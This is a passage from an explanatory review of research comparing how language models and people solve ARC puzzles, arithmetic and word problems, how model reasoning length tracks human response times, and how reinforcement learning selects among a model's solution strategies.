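The figure of 7% for people is also uncertain. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules for correct answers, and the 2023 study collected no rules for wrong ones. The human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, if every unclassified rule was unintended or wrong, and about 9% if we leave those rules out. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since a vague description of a correct answer is weak evidence of an odd method.

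A written rule may not describe how a model reached its answer, but when puzzles were encoded as digits, o3's grid matched its stated rule about 98% of the time. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model gave the same kind of rule on all three attempts only about 55% of the time, which suggests that a model doesn't have one fixed way of solving a given puzzle.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. On ARC-AGI-1, the current name for the original ARC puzzles, its scores in two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The puzzles and the model were the same, so the encoding must have caused most of the drop.

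The researchers think this happened because GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles written as digits and had come to depend too much on that format. The symbols may also split into tokens that are harder for the model to use. A person sees the colors themselves and would hardly notice if a computer stored them under different codes.

### Larger and broader tests in 2026

The three models in the main comparison date from 2025, and the ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation, such as recoloring or moving them. Their collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each.

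Mondorf and colleagues tested eight models whose parameters are public. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It may often have found a rule that works on only some grids, as Gemini did when it sorted shapes by color code, or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. Even someone who got 90% of grids right, with independent errors, would complete all ten only 35% of the time. The researchers did not test people or classify the models' rules.

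For each puzzle, researchers recorded the model's internal vector at the end of the third example, when the model had read everything it needed to infer the rule. They then measured how often a puzzle's vector was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. Chance would give 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure rose from 61.6% at the start to 73.4% in a later layer. Grouping the puzzles by concept instead, such as inside and outside, gave 64.5% in that later layer.

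In the early layers, the vectors grouped mainly by the layout of the grid, so the model seems to convert rows of digits into something more abstract as it processes them. Visual similarity between grids explains little of the grouping by operation, because the figure of 73.4% fell only to 71.6% when Mondorf and colleagues compared puzzles that looked alike. However, the finding is a correlation. The researchers didn't test whether changing the vectors would change the model's answers, so the model may not use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

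Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use a rule in several ways. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

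The three strongest models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual form. The five models each passed all five tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, which was 25 to 52 points below their usual scores. Some of this drop is expected, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and no group of people took the five tests, so the drop doesn't measure the gap between models and people.

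### ARC-AGI scores and the test setup

Current models do very well on ARC puzzles, so an unusual method doesn't imply a lack of ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. People can solve all the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The scores of OpenAI's recent models depend heavily on how much of their earlier reasoning they can use at each move. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses the record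 when it gets long.

At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the second. Its best score in the second setup was 99.9%, at a lower effort. Faisal also reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% in the second setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

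OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved between moves, as a person's train of thought would be. A low score can therefore result from the form in which a model receives its own past work.

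GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote out how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game. A person watching the screen would probably not need to write any of that down.

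## Whether models and people find the same problems hard

Two solvers can use different rules and still find the same problems hard. Researchers can test for this without knowing how either solver works, by comparing how long people take on each problem with how many tokens a model writes before answering.

### Response times and reasoning length

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared how hard people and DeepSeek-R1 found seven types of problem, including arithmetic, formal logic and ARC's colored grids. They counted the model's tokens instead of timing it because its speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

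*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the two main results as correlations. A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 when there is no linear trend.

Among problems of the same type, such as sums, the correlation between token counts and human times averaged 0.57 across types. Token counts therefore account for roughly a third of the variation in human times within a type (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

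Across tasks, the correlation between average human time and average number of tokens was 0.97, with each type of problem counted once.

The across-task correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. If sums took people about 5 seconds and the model 300 tokens, while grid puzzles took people a minute and the model 10,000 tokens, the averages would line up even if the model's token counts for individual sums were random. The correlation also rests on only seven points, with arithmetic taking the least time for people and the fewest tokens for models, and ARC taking the most of both. The within-task correlation is a harder test, because a model can't do well on it just by writing more about grids than about sums.

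### Three criticisms and the replies

Three letters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, questioned what the match means. De Varda and colleagues replied to each, and Hu and Wang summarize the exchange.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues doubted that the number of tokens a model uses reflects how many a problem needs. They changed the setting that controls how much GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, reasons before answering. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks, and the model wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They concluded that the length may come from learned wordiness. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the reasoning is linked to accuracy and varies with known sources of difficulty. On this view, the model writes a minimum amount even for trivial problems like 2 + 2, and writes more for harder ones.

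Yueqing Hu objected that the written reasoning might help the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. The reply was that the length of the text can track difficulty even if the text isn't an accurate record, and that people's accounts of their own thinking aren't fully accurate either.

That reply is enough for predicting human times, but it is less satisfying if tokens are supposed to measure effort. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* found that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, which the researchers could detect from the models' internal vectors. Stopping early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Performative Thinking?*, which trained transformers from scratch to examine the same question, calls the correlation between length and difficulty brittle.

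Marin Dujmović made the more general objection that two systems, such as a bird and a car, can behave in correlated ways and work quite differently inside. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They claim that people and models distribute effort over problems similarly, which could be true even if the steps they take are entirely different, and they think this similarity needs an explanation either way.

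### Changing the effort setting and the training

In May 2026, Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. The within-task correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and task, but each stayed nearly the same at all three settings. The across-task correlation was about 0.89 at every setting.

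However, the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, average length was about the same at high and low effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting only puts a ceiling on length, and that training has already fixed how a model distributes its tokens. That is plausible, but if the models wrote nearly the same amount at both settings, the match had little chance to change. The statistical tests were inconclusive, though they leaned toward no difference.

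The same problem weakens Vankov's argument. If raising the effort doesn't lengthen the reasoning, unchanged accuracy can't show that longer reasoning is useless.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways:

- addition with subtraction
- sums without a carry and sums with one
- two numbers with three
- one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers

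The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these are closer to 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, because the setting had so little effect. People were clearly slower when a sum in digits required a carry, but not when the sum was in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more when a sum in digits required a carry, while the smaller model matched the human pattern less well. A general tendency to be wordy wouldn't easily explain why GPT-OSS-120B resembled people in this specific way.

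How a model learned to reason seems to matter more than its effort setting. Developers often train one model to imitate the written reasoning of another, a method called distillation. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which the average correlation between reasoning length and human times was 0.64 for teachers trained with reinforcement learning and 0.34 for the students that imitated them, although the students still wrote long reasoning.

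One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning penalizes a model for stopping too early on a hard problem, because its answer is then more likely to be wrong. Imitation instead rewards the student for writing what the teacher wrote, whether or not the student needs it to solve the problem. The teachers and students were different models, though, so the training method may not explain the whole drop.

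### Deciding when to stop

A solver can take longer on hard problems and still be bad at deciding which attempts deserve more time. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separated the two by reanalyzing the data from de Varda and colleagues. These invented numbers show how a solver can do one well and the other badly.

| Solver and puzzle | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
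|---|---|---|
| Person, easy puzzle | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Person, hard puzzle | 200 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Model, easy puzzle | 2,000 tokens | 2,600 tokens |
| Model, hard puzzle | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |

Both solvers spend more on the hard puzzle, so their efforts correlate. But the person's failures are short and the model's are long.

Wang found that across 400 ARC puzzles, models tended to reason longer on the puzzles that took people longer, although the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

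Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter made a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter made 79. Adjusting for the number of changes roughly halved the difference in time between human successes and failures. Wang found more words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", in the models' failed attempts than in their successful attempts of similar length.

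To explain when a solver should continue, Wang uses a standard formula for the value of one more step of thought:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] - \kappa$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the solver's expected gain from stopping after $t$ steps with the best answer so far, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for taking another step. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the result is positive. Suppose another minute would raise someone's chance of solving a puzzle by two percentage points, and a solution is worth a dollar to them. The minute is then worth two cents, and many people would rather stop.

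A model trained only on whether its answer is correct isn't penalized for extra tokens until it reaches the length limit, so $\kappa$ is close to zero. Even a tiny chance of improvement would then justify continuing. This fits Wang's results, but the study didn't vary the penalty for tokens or any other part of training. On a set of relational problems, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong, even though it doesn't write separate reasoning before its answer, so training to reason can't be the only cause.

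The ARC result has two weaknesses. The data contain only one attempt per model per puzzle, so Wang could compare different models on the same puzzle but not one model's good and bad attempts at it. The four models with the most data also failed 80% to 95% of their scored puzzles, so their few successes are an unusual sample.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. On short stories that required intuitive judgments about physical and social situations, the estimated differences had the same directions as on ARC, although the human difference was small and could be due to chance. When Wang analyzed people and models separately on the relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both. A joint analysis still found a difference between the two groups, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

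Letting a model reason for a long time can be worthwhile even if some long attempts fail, as long as the extra reasoning turns enough other failures into successes. Wang proposes measuring how much the extra tokens help by giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same problems.

### Choosing the best explanation

In logic problems, a model could learn which forms usually need long answers and write more whenever one appears, even if the problem doesn't require more work. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence.

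One item begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with people having to make something seem like part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the solver can't tell this, or how hard the choice is, from the form of the sentences. A model might still learn to recognize vague wording, so the design makes this shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

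Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such items, 40 per person. Longer items took longer to read, and length alone correlated at 0.67 with human times. Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people and models, which Hu and Wang had not done in their main correlations. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest, explaining about 35% of the variation that any model could have explained, given the noise in the human times.

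A single attempt by a model is also noisy. Averaging 25 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, which chose tokens with some randomness, raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Studies that use one attempt per problem may therefore understate the match between models and people.

DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Together with the distillation result, this suggests that reinforcement learning may strengthen the match, though some match seems to exist without training to reason.

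People and models also tended to fail on the same items. Human accuracy was 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on items that at least three quarters got wrong, which is about what guessing between two options would give. Some of those harder items may have had a debatable official answer, which would make people and models appear to share a weakness. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, also found that people and models made similar errors in everyday reasoning.

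### Code, word puzzles and exam questions

Researchers can also compare difficulty by accuracy, which doesn't require a record of the model's reasoning. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students. Each predicted the output of short programs that the researchers had made harder to read, for instance by giving variables meaningless or misleading names or scrambling the order of the code.

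The rank correlation with human accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the three models without reasoning training. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but got only 3% to 6% of its answers right, so agreement about difficulty didn't require much ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another of the reasoning models, had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text and still reached 0.37, so imitation doesn't remove every kind of agreement with people.

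Misleading names affected some people and models differently. The most experienced students were right 40% of the time on the original programs and 56% when the names were misleading, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and followed the code. The best model's accuracy fell from 64% to 52%. The study had only 50 students in total, so the most experienced students' improvement may be partly due to chance.

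Human response times rose when the researchers first replaced the names, then stayed roughly level as the code got harder, while the models' reasoning mostly kept getting longer. This resembles Wang's finding, but Le and colleagues measured the models' reasoning on a different set of programs than the students saw.

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. For example, the clues for "advocaat" are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession, because the word is a coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch for lawyer. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles and were right 54% of the time overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, was right 88.8% of the time.

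| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% |

The model did worst on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, but it still solved most of them. People could have solved some of these puzzles, since chance alone would have left about 20 unsolved by all three people if every puzzle had been equally hard. Puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both people and models, so word familiarity probably explains some of the agreement.

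People and models also both ran out of ideas, but they reacted differently. One person who attempted all 200 puzzles gave no answer to 47 of the 79 they missed. When GPT-5.6 models gave no answer, they had mostly repeated the same candidates until they reached the token limit.

A model that solves problems easily can still be poor at estimating how hard people find them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models questions from medical, English and university admission exams, along with the correct answers, and asked how hard students would find them. The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty measured on real students. The correlation was 0.41 for admission-test mathematics and 0.13 for the medical questions.

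Stronger models weren't reliably better at estimating how hard questions are for students. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the student data, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed more with one another than with the student data, and the stronger ones tended to underestimate difficulty. Asking GPT-5 to imagine students of different abilities and averaging the estimates raised its correlation to 0.47.

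Li and colleagues also calculated difficulty from the models' own mistakes. They used the Rasch model, in which a solver of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Difficulty calculated this way matched the student data even worse than the models' estimates did, because the models correctly answered many questions that students found hard. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use models to label the difficulty of training tasks for people, or human labels to choose tasks for models. The result doesn't contradict the timing studies, since Li and colleagues didn't compare the length of the models' reasoning with how long students took.

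### Similar effort with different methods

Different methods can produce the same pattern of effort. When the train puzzle has more trains, a person looking for the feature shared by the eastbound ones has more to compare, and a model that lists every train has more to write. Their efforts could correlate almost perfectly across puzzles of different sizes, even though only the person finds the rule.

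In the study by de Varda and colleagues, ARC took the most effort for both people and models. Yet on the similar ConceptARC puzzles, o3 relied on unintended rules much more often than people did. MIT News reports that de Varda and colleagues still want to know whether models represent information as the brain does and how models turn that information into solutions.

A correlation is more informative about method when the methods being compared predict different amounts of work. Once someone has found the red-car rule, extending a list of ten trains to a hundred should add only a little checking if the new trains fit the rule. The carry result comes closest to such a test in these studies, because a carry adds a step for a solver who adds column by column. It is reasonable evidence that GPT-OSS-120B and people share part of a method for sums written in digits, but it can't be extended to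 grid puzzles or code. The timing studies used models with public parameters, and none included the leading closed models.

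## How reinforcement learning selects among solution strategies

A model that can already solve a type of problem in several ways uses some of them more often than others. Reinforcement learning changes these frequencies, and a short calculation gives the direction and approximate speed of the change.

### The selection rule

Suppose a model uses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the strategy then earns the reward with probability $r_i$. The average success rate is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. To see how training changes the probabilities, we can write each one in terms of a logit, $z_i$, which is a score that can take any value:

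$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one logit makes that strategy more probable and all the others less probable. For a small increase in $z_i$, $p_i$ rises at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and every other $p_j$ falls at the rate $p_i p_j$. Multiplying these changes by the success rates and adding them gives the effect on the average:

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

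Training that follows this gradient raises the logit of every strategy that does better than average and lowers the rest. The size of each change is also proportional to $p_i$, because only attempts that use a strategy provide information about it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derived the same rule and proved that if the success rates stay fixed, every strategy except the best eventually disappears.

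Suppose a model uses a common strategy 98% of the time, with a 30% success rate, and a rare one 2% of the time, with a 90% success rate. The average success rate is 0.312, so the push on the rare strategy is 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.312), or about 0.012. Once both are equally common, the average is 0.6 and the push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 0.15, which is almost 13 times as strong.

| Share of attempts using the better strategy | Average success rate | Push on its logit | Groups of eight that contain no example of it |
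|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.312 | 0.012 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.360 | 0.054 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.840 | 0.054 | Practically none |

If training follows the gradient exactly, the better strategy takes nearly as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 4% to 50%.

In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero. In the 85% of groups where all eight attempts use the common strategy, its successes and failures therefore cancel out, and the balance between the strategies doesn't change. Any change comes from the other 15% of groups. Suppose one of these contains one attempt with the better strategy, which passes, and seven with the common strategy, two of which pass. All three successes get the same advantage, +1.29, so the better strategy gains on the common one only because its attempts pass more often.

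A training step usually covers many problems, which makes a rare strategy more likely to appear in it. With 32 problems and eight attempts at each, a strategy that the model uses in 2% of attempts would be missing from fewer than 1% of steps. But if the model uses it only once in 5,000 attempts, it would be missing from about 95% of steps.

A mediocre strategy can also become more common before a better one replaces it. If nearly all other attempts fail, a strategy that succeeds 30% of the time is above average, so training strengthens it at first. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes this pattern in a small simulation, where the rare, better answer became more common only if training went on long enough.

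### What the simplification leaves out

The rule treats success rates as fixed, although a model can get better at a strategy by practicing it. It also treats strategies as separate, but in a real model they share parameters, so strengthening one solution can strengthen or weaken others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) estimated these effects for correct solutions to mathematics problems. Solutions that used the same method tended to reinforce each other, while solutions that used different methods had little effect on each other or a slightly negative one. This somewhat supports treating a strategy as a unit.

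The penalty for moving away from the reference model changes the result too. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best mix of strategies is

$$p_i \;\propto\; p_i^{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where $p_i^{\text{ref}}$ is how often the reference model uses strategy $i$. In the example above, a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ would still give the better strategy more than 99.9% of attempts. A strong one of $\beta = 1$ would hold it at 3.6%. A strong penalty therefore preserves bad habits as well as variety.

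When two strategies are equally successful, training can favor the one that starts out more common. Suppose a model given the train puzzle lists the labels in 20% of its attempts, states the red-car rule in 10% and fails in 70%, and that the verifier accepts both the list and the rule. If training follows the gradient above, the list accounts for about 92% of attempts and the rule for about 7% by the time failures have fallen to 1%. Barzdukas and colleagues proved the general result that the ratio between two equally good strategies keeps growing in favor of the initially more common one. However, this effect depends on the algorithm. With the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, the ratio would stay at two to one.

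Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the rule on a real language model. They trained a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with equal probability. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were otherwise the same. The model probably hadn't forgotten the answers, since it could still give them when the label was A. The experiment is artificial, but it shows how training on one kind of task can select a strategy that fails on another.

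### Forward and backward reasoning

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied a case where the best strategy depends on the problem. They used arithmetic with only the numbers 0 to 10, which wraps around after 10 as a clock does after 12, so 9 + 4 is 2. They replaced the numbers in each problem with arbitrary symbols so the model would rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

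The problems use arithmetic modulo 11. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and asks for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, the number was 10.

Forward reasoning carries out the steps in order, while backward reasoning starts at the end and undoes them. Either strategy can solve both types of problem, but each is awkward on the type it doesn't suit. For example, forward reasoning on the inversion problem above produces the equation $x + 3 + 1 = 3$, which the model then has to solve.

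The researchers taught these strategies to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. They trained one version on only forward solutions, another on only backward solutions, and a third on both, assigned at random regardless of problem type. They then trained all three with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding correct final answers. These are the percentages of new six-to-nine-step problems each version solved on a single attempt.

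| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, evaluation only | After, inversion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

The models with one strategy became nearly perfect on the type of problem it suited, but on the other type they stayed close to the 9% accuracy of guessing among 11 symbols. The model with both strategies learned in only about 40 training steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. This result fits the rule above if we apply it separately to each type of problem.

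The model also got better at carrying out a strategy, which the researchers call strategy improvement. The backward-only model had no other strategy to select, yet its score on inversion problems rose from 39% to 96%. Improvement took longer than selection and required harder problems. When the researchers instead ran reinforcement learning on problems of two to five steps, the backward-only model's score on the longer inversion problems fell to 26%.

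The same easier training raised the model with both strategies from 64% to 92% on long evaluation problems, but only from 27% to 32% on long inversion problems. The low inversion score doesn't show that selection failed, because 32% is between the backward-only model's scores before and after the same training. The model with both strategies may have been choosing backward reasoning nearly every time and still making mistakes in it.

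A strategy can become more common simply because the training problems suit it. When researchers made 90% of the training problems evaluation problems, the model used forward reasoning in about 90% of its attempts. They suggest that this kind of selection could also explain why other models backtrack more after reinforcement learning.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to combine skills by chaining several small problems, with each answer feeding into the next. If the worked solutions included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. If the solutions included only the separate skills, reinforcement learning didn't help at all. The researchers note that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. How much of the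 combination a model has to see beforehand probably depends on the task.

The experiment is less informative about rare strategies, because each strategy began with about half of the attempts, the split at which training shifts the balance most strongly. Selection also depended on the training settings. When the learning rate was five times higher, the model with both strategies finished at 51% to 54% in three of four tests, about what one strategy achieves alone.

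### Long and short solutions to parity

A transformer can easily find the parity of a long string of bits if it writes out the running parity as it goes. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning would favor this strategy when most of the training examples did not use it, in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch on strings of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer.

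During pretraining, the models learned to write long solutions correctly but not to produce the answer directly. With random sampling, a model wrote a long, correct solution about 25% of the time and guessed the other 75%. When it always chose its most probable next token, it stopped early and was right only half the time. After a short period of reinforcement learning, it wrote the long solution and reached 100% accuracy.

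The simplest algorithm the researchers used, called STaR, continues training the model on its own successful attempts. If a share $p$ of attempts are long and always correct, and the short ones are correct half the time, the share of long solutions among the successes is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The share of long solutions rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73% over three rounds. Their odds double each round because a long solution is twice as likely to be correct as a short one. Once the share passes one third, the model is more likely to continue after the first token than to stop, so it writes a full solution even when it always picks the most probable token. A strategy that starts at 1% passes one third after six rounds.

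In the earlier example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the odds of the model using the better strategy rather than the common one would triple each round, and the better strategy would overtake the common one after four rounds. A strategy's rarity is therefore less of a problem for this algorithm than for ordinary gradient steps, as long as the model samples the strategy at all.

Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern in multiplication. When only 10% or 25% of the pretraining examples included worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised models' accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from near zero to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked solutions, however, the models never learned during pretraining to work through the multiplication step by step, and reinforcement learning failed too.

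Researchers also trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on school mathematics, with written reasoning in just 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model that had seen the reasoning in every example. It then kept improving, and its solutions began to differ from those in the examples. The researchers suggest that by that point it was drawing on its pretraining.

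### Habits from pretraining

In the parity experiment, one strategy worked and the other amounted to guessing. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied a less clear-cut choice by training models from scratch on mathematics data with known solution styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two recognizable formats, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the models wrote almost entirely in one of these formats, usually the one that had been most accurate beforehand.

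A 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. During reinforcement learning, it switched almost completely to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model began with a similar mix, and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but this time the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower.

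The selection rule can't produce that result if success rates stay fixed. Solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format may have improved faster at the start of training, or chance may have favored them in the early samples, but we can't tell which from the experiment. The format that came to dominate also depended on model size. The 150-million-parameter models mostly settled on TinyGSM's simple code, while models with a billion parameters tended to use ordinary language, probably because they could use it more accurately.

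*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar low level, but after identical training Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

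Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and went back after a failed attempt more often than Llama did. Researchers gave Llama examples of these habits and of two others, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Llama then reached Qwen's level after reinforcement learning, and it did just as well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer. With examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% accuracy, so having room to write more wasn't enough.

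When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. A person might well work backward from 32 by looking for a multiple of 4, but in this setting the model apparently got more reward from trying combinations and checking them. Late in training, Qwen even stopped commenting on why an attempt had failed and just tried one combination after another until it found a solution.

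### Improvement from random rewards

If rewards are random, every strategy has the same success rate, so the selection rule should neither strengthen nor weaken any of them. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Before training, the model wrote Python-like code in 65% of its solutions without running it, and training with spurious rewards raised this to more than 90%. This model's solutions were more accurate when they included code, so getting it to write code more often could raise its score without teaching it any mathematics.

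Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which limits how much credit GRPO gives for changing a token's probability in one step. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1 gets no further credit for rising above 0.12. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the limit doesn't restrict its increase. Clipping can therefore favor what the model already tends to write.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to account for the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead points to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also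 largely vanished on AIME problems from 2025, which are newer than the model.

Shao and colleagues had found little or no benefit from random rewards in Llama and OLMo, an open research model. The more recent *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, which contamination can't easily explain. Apparently, the instruction alone led the model to produce useful habits, and some of the random updates then strengthened them.

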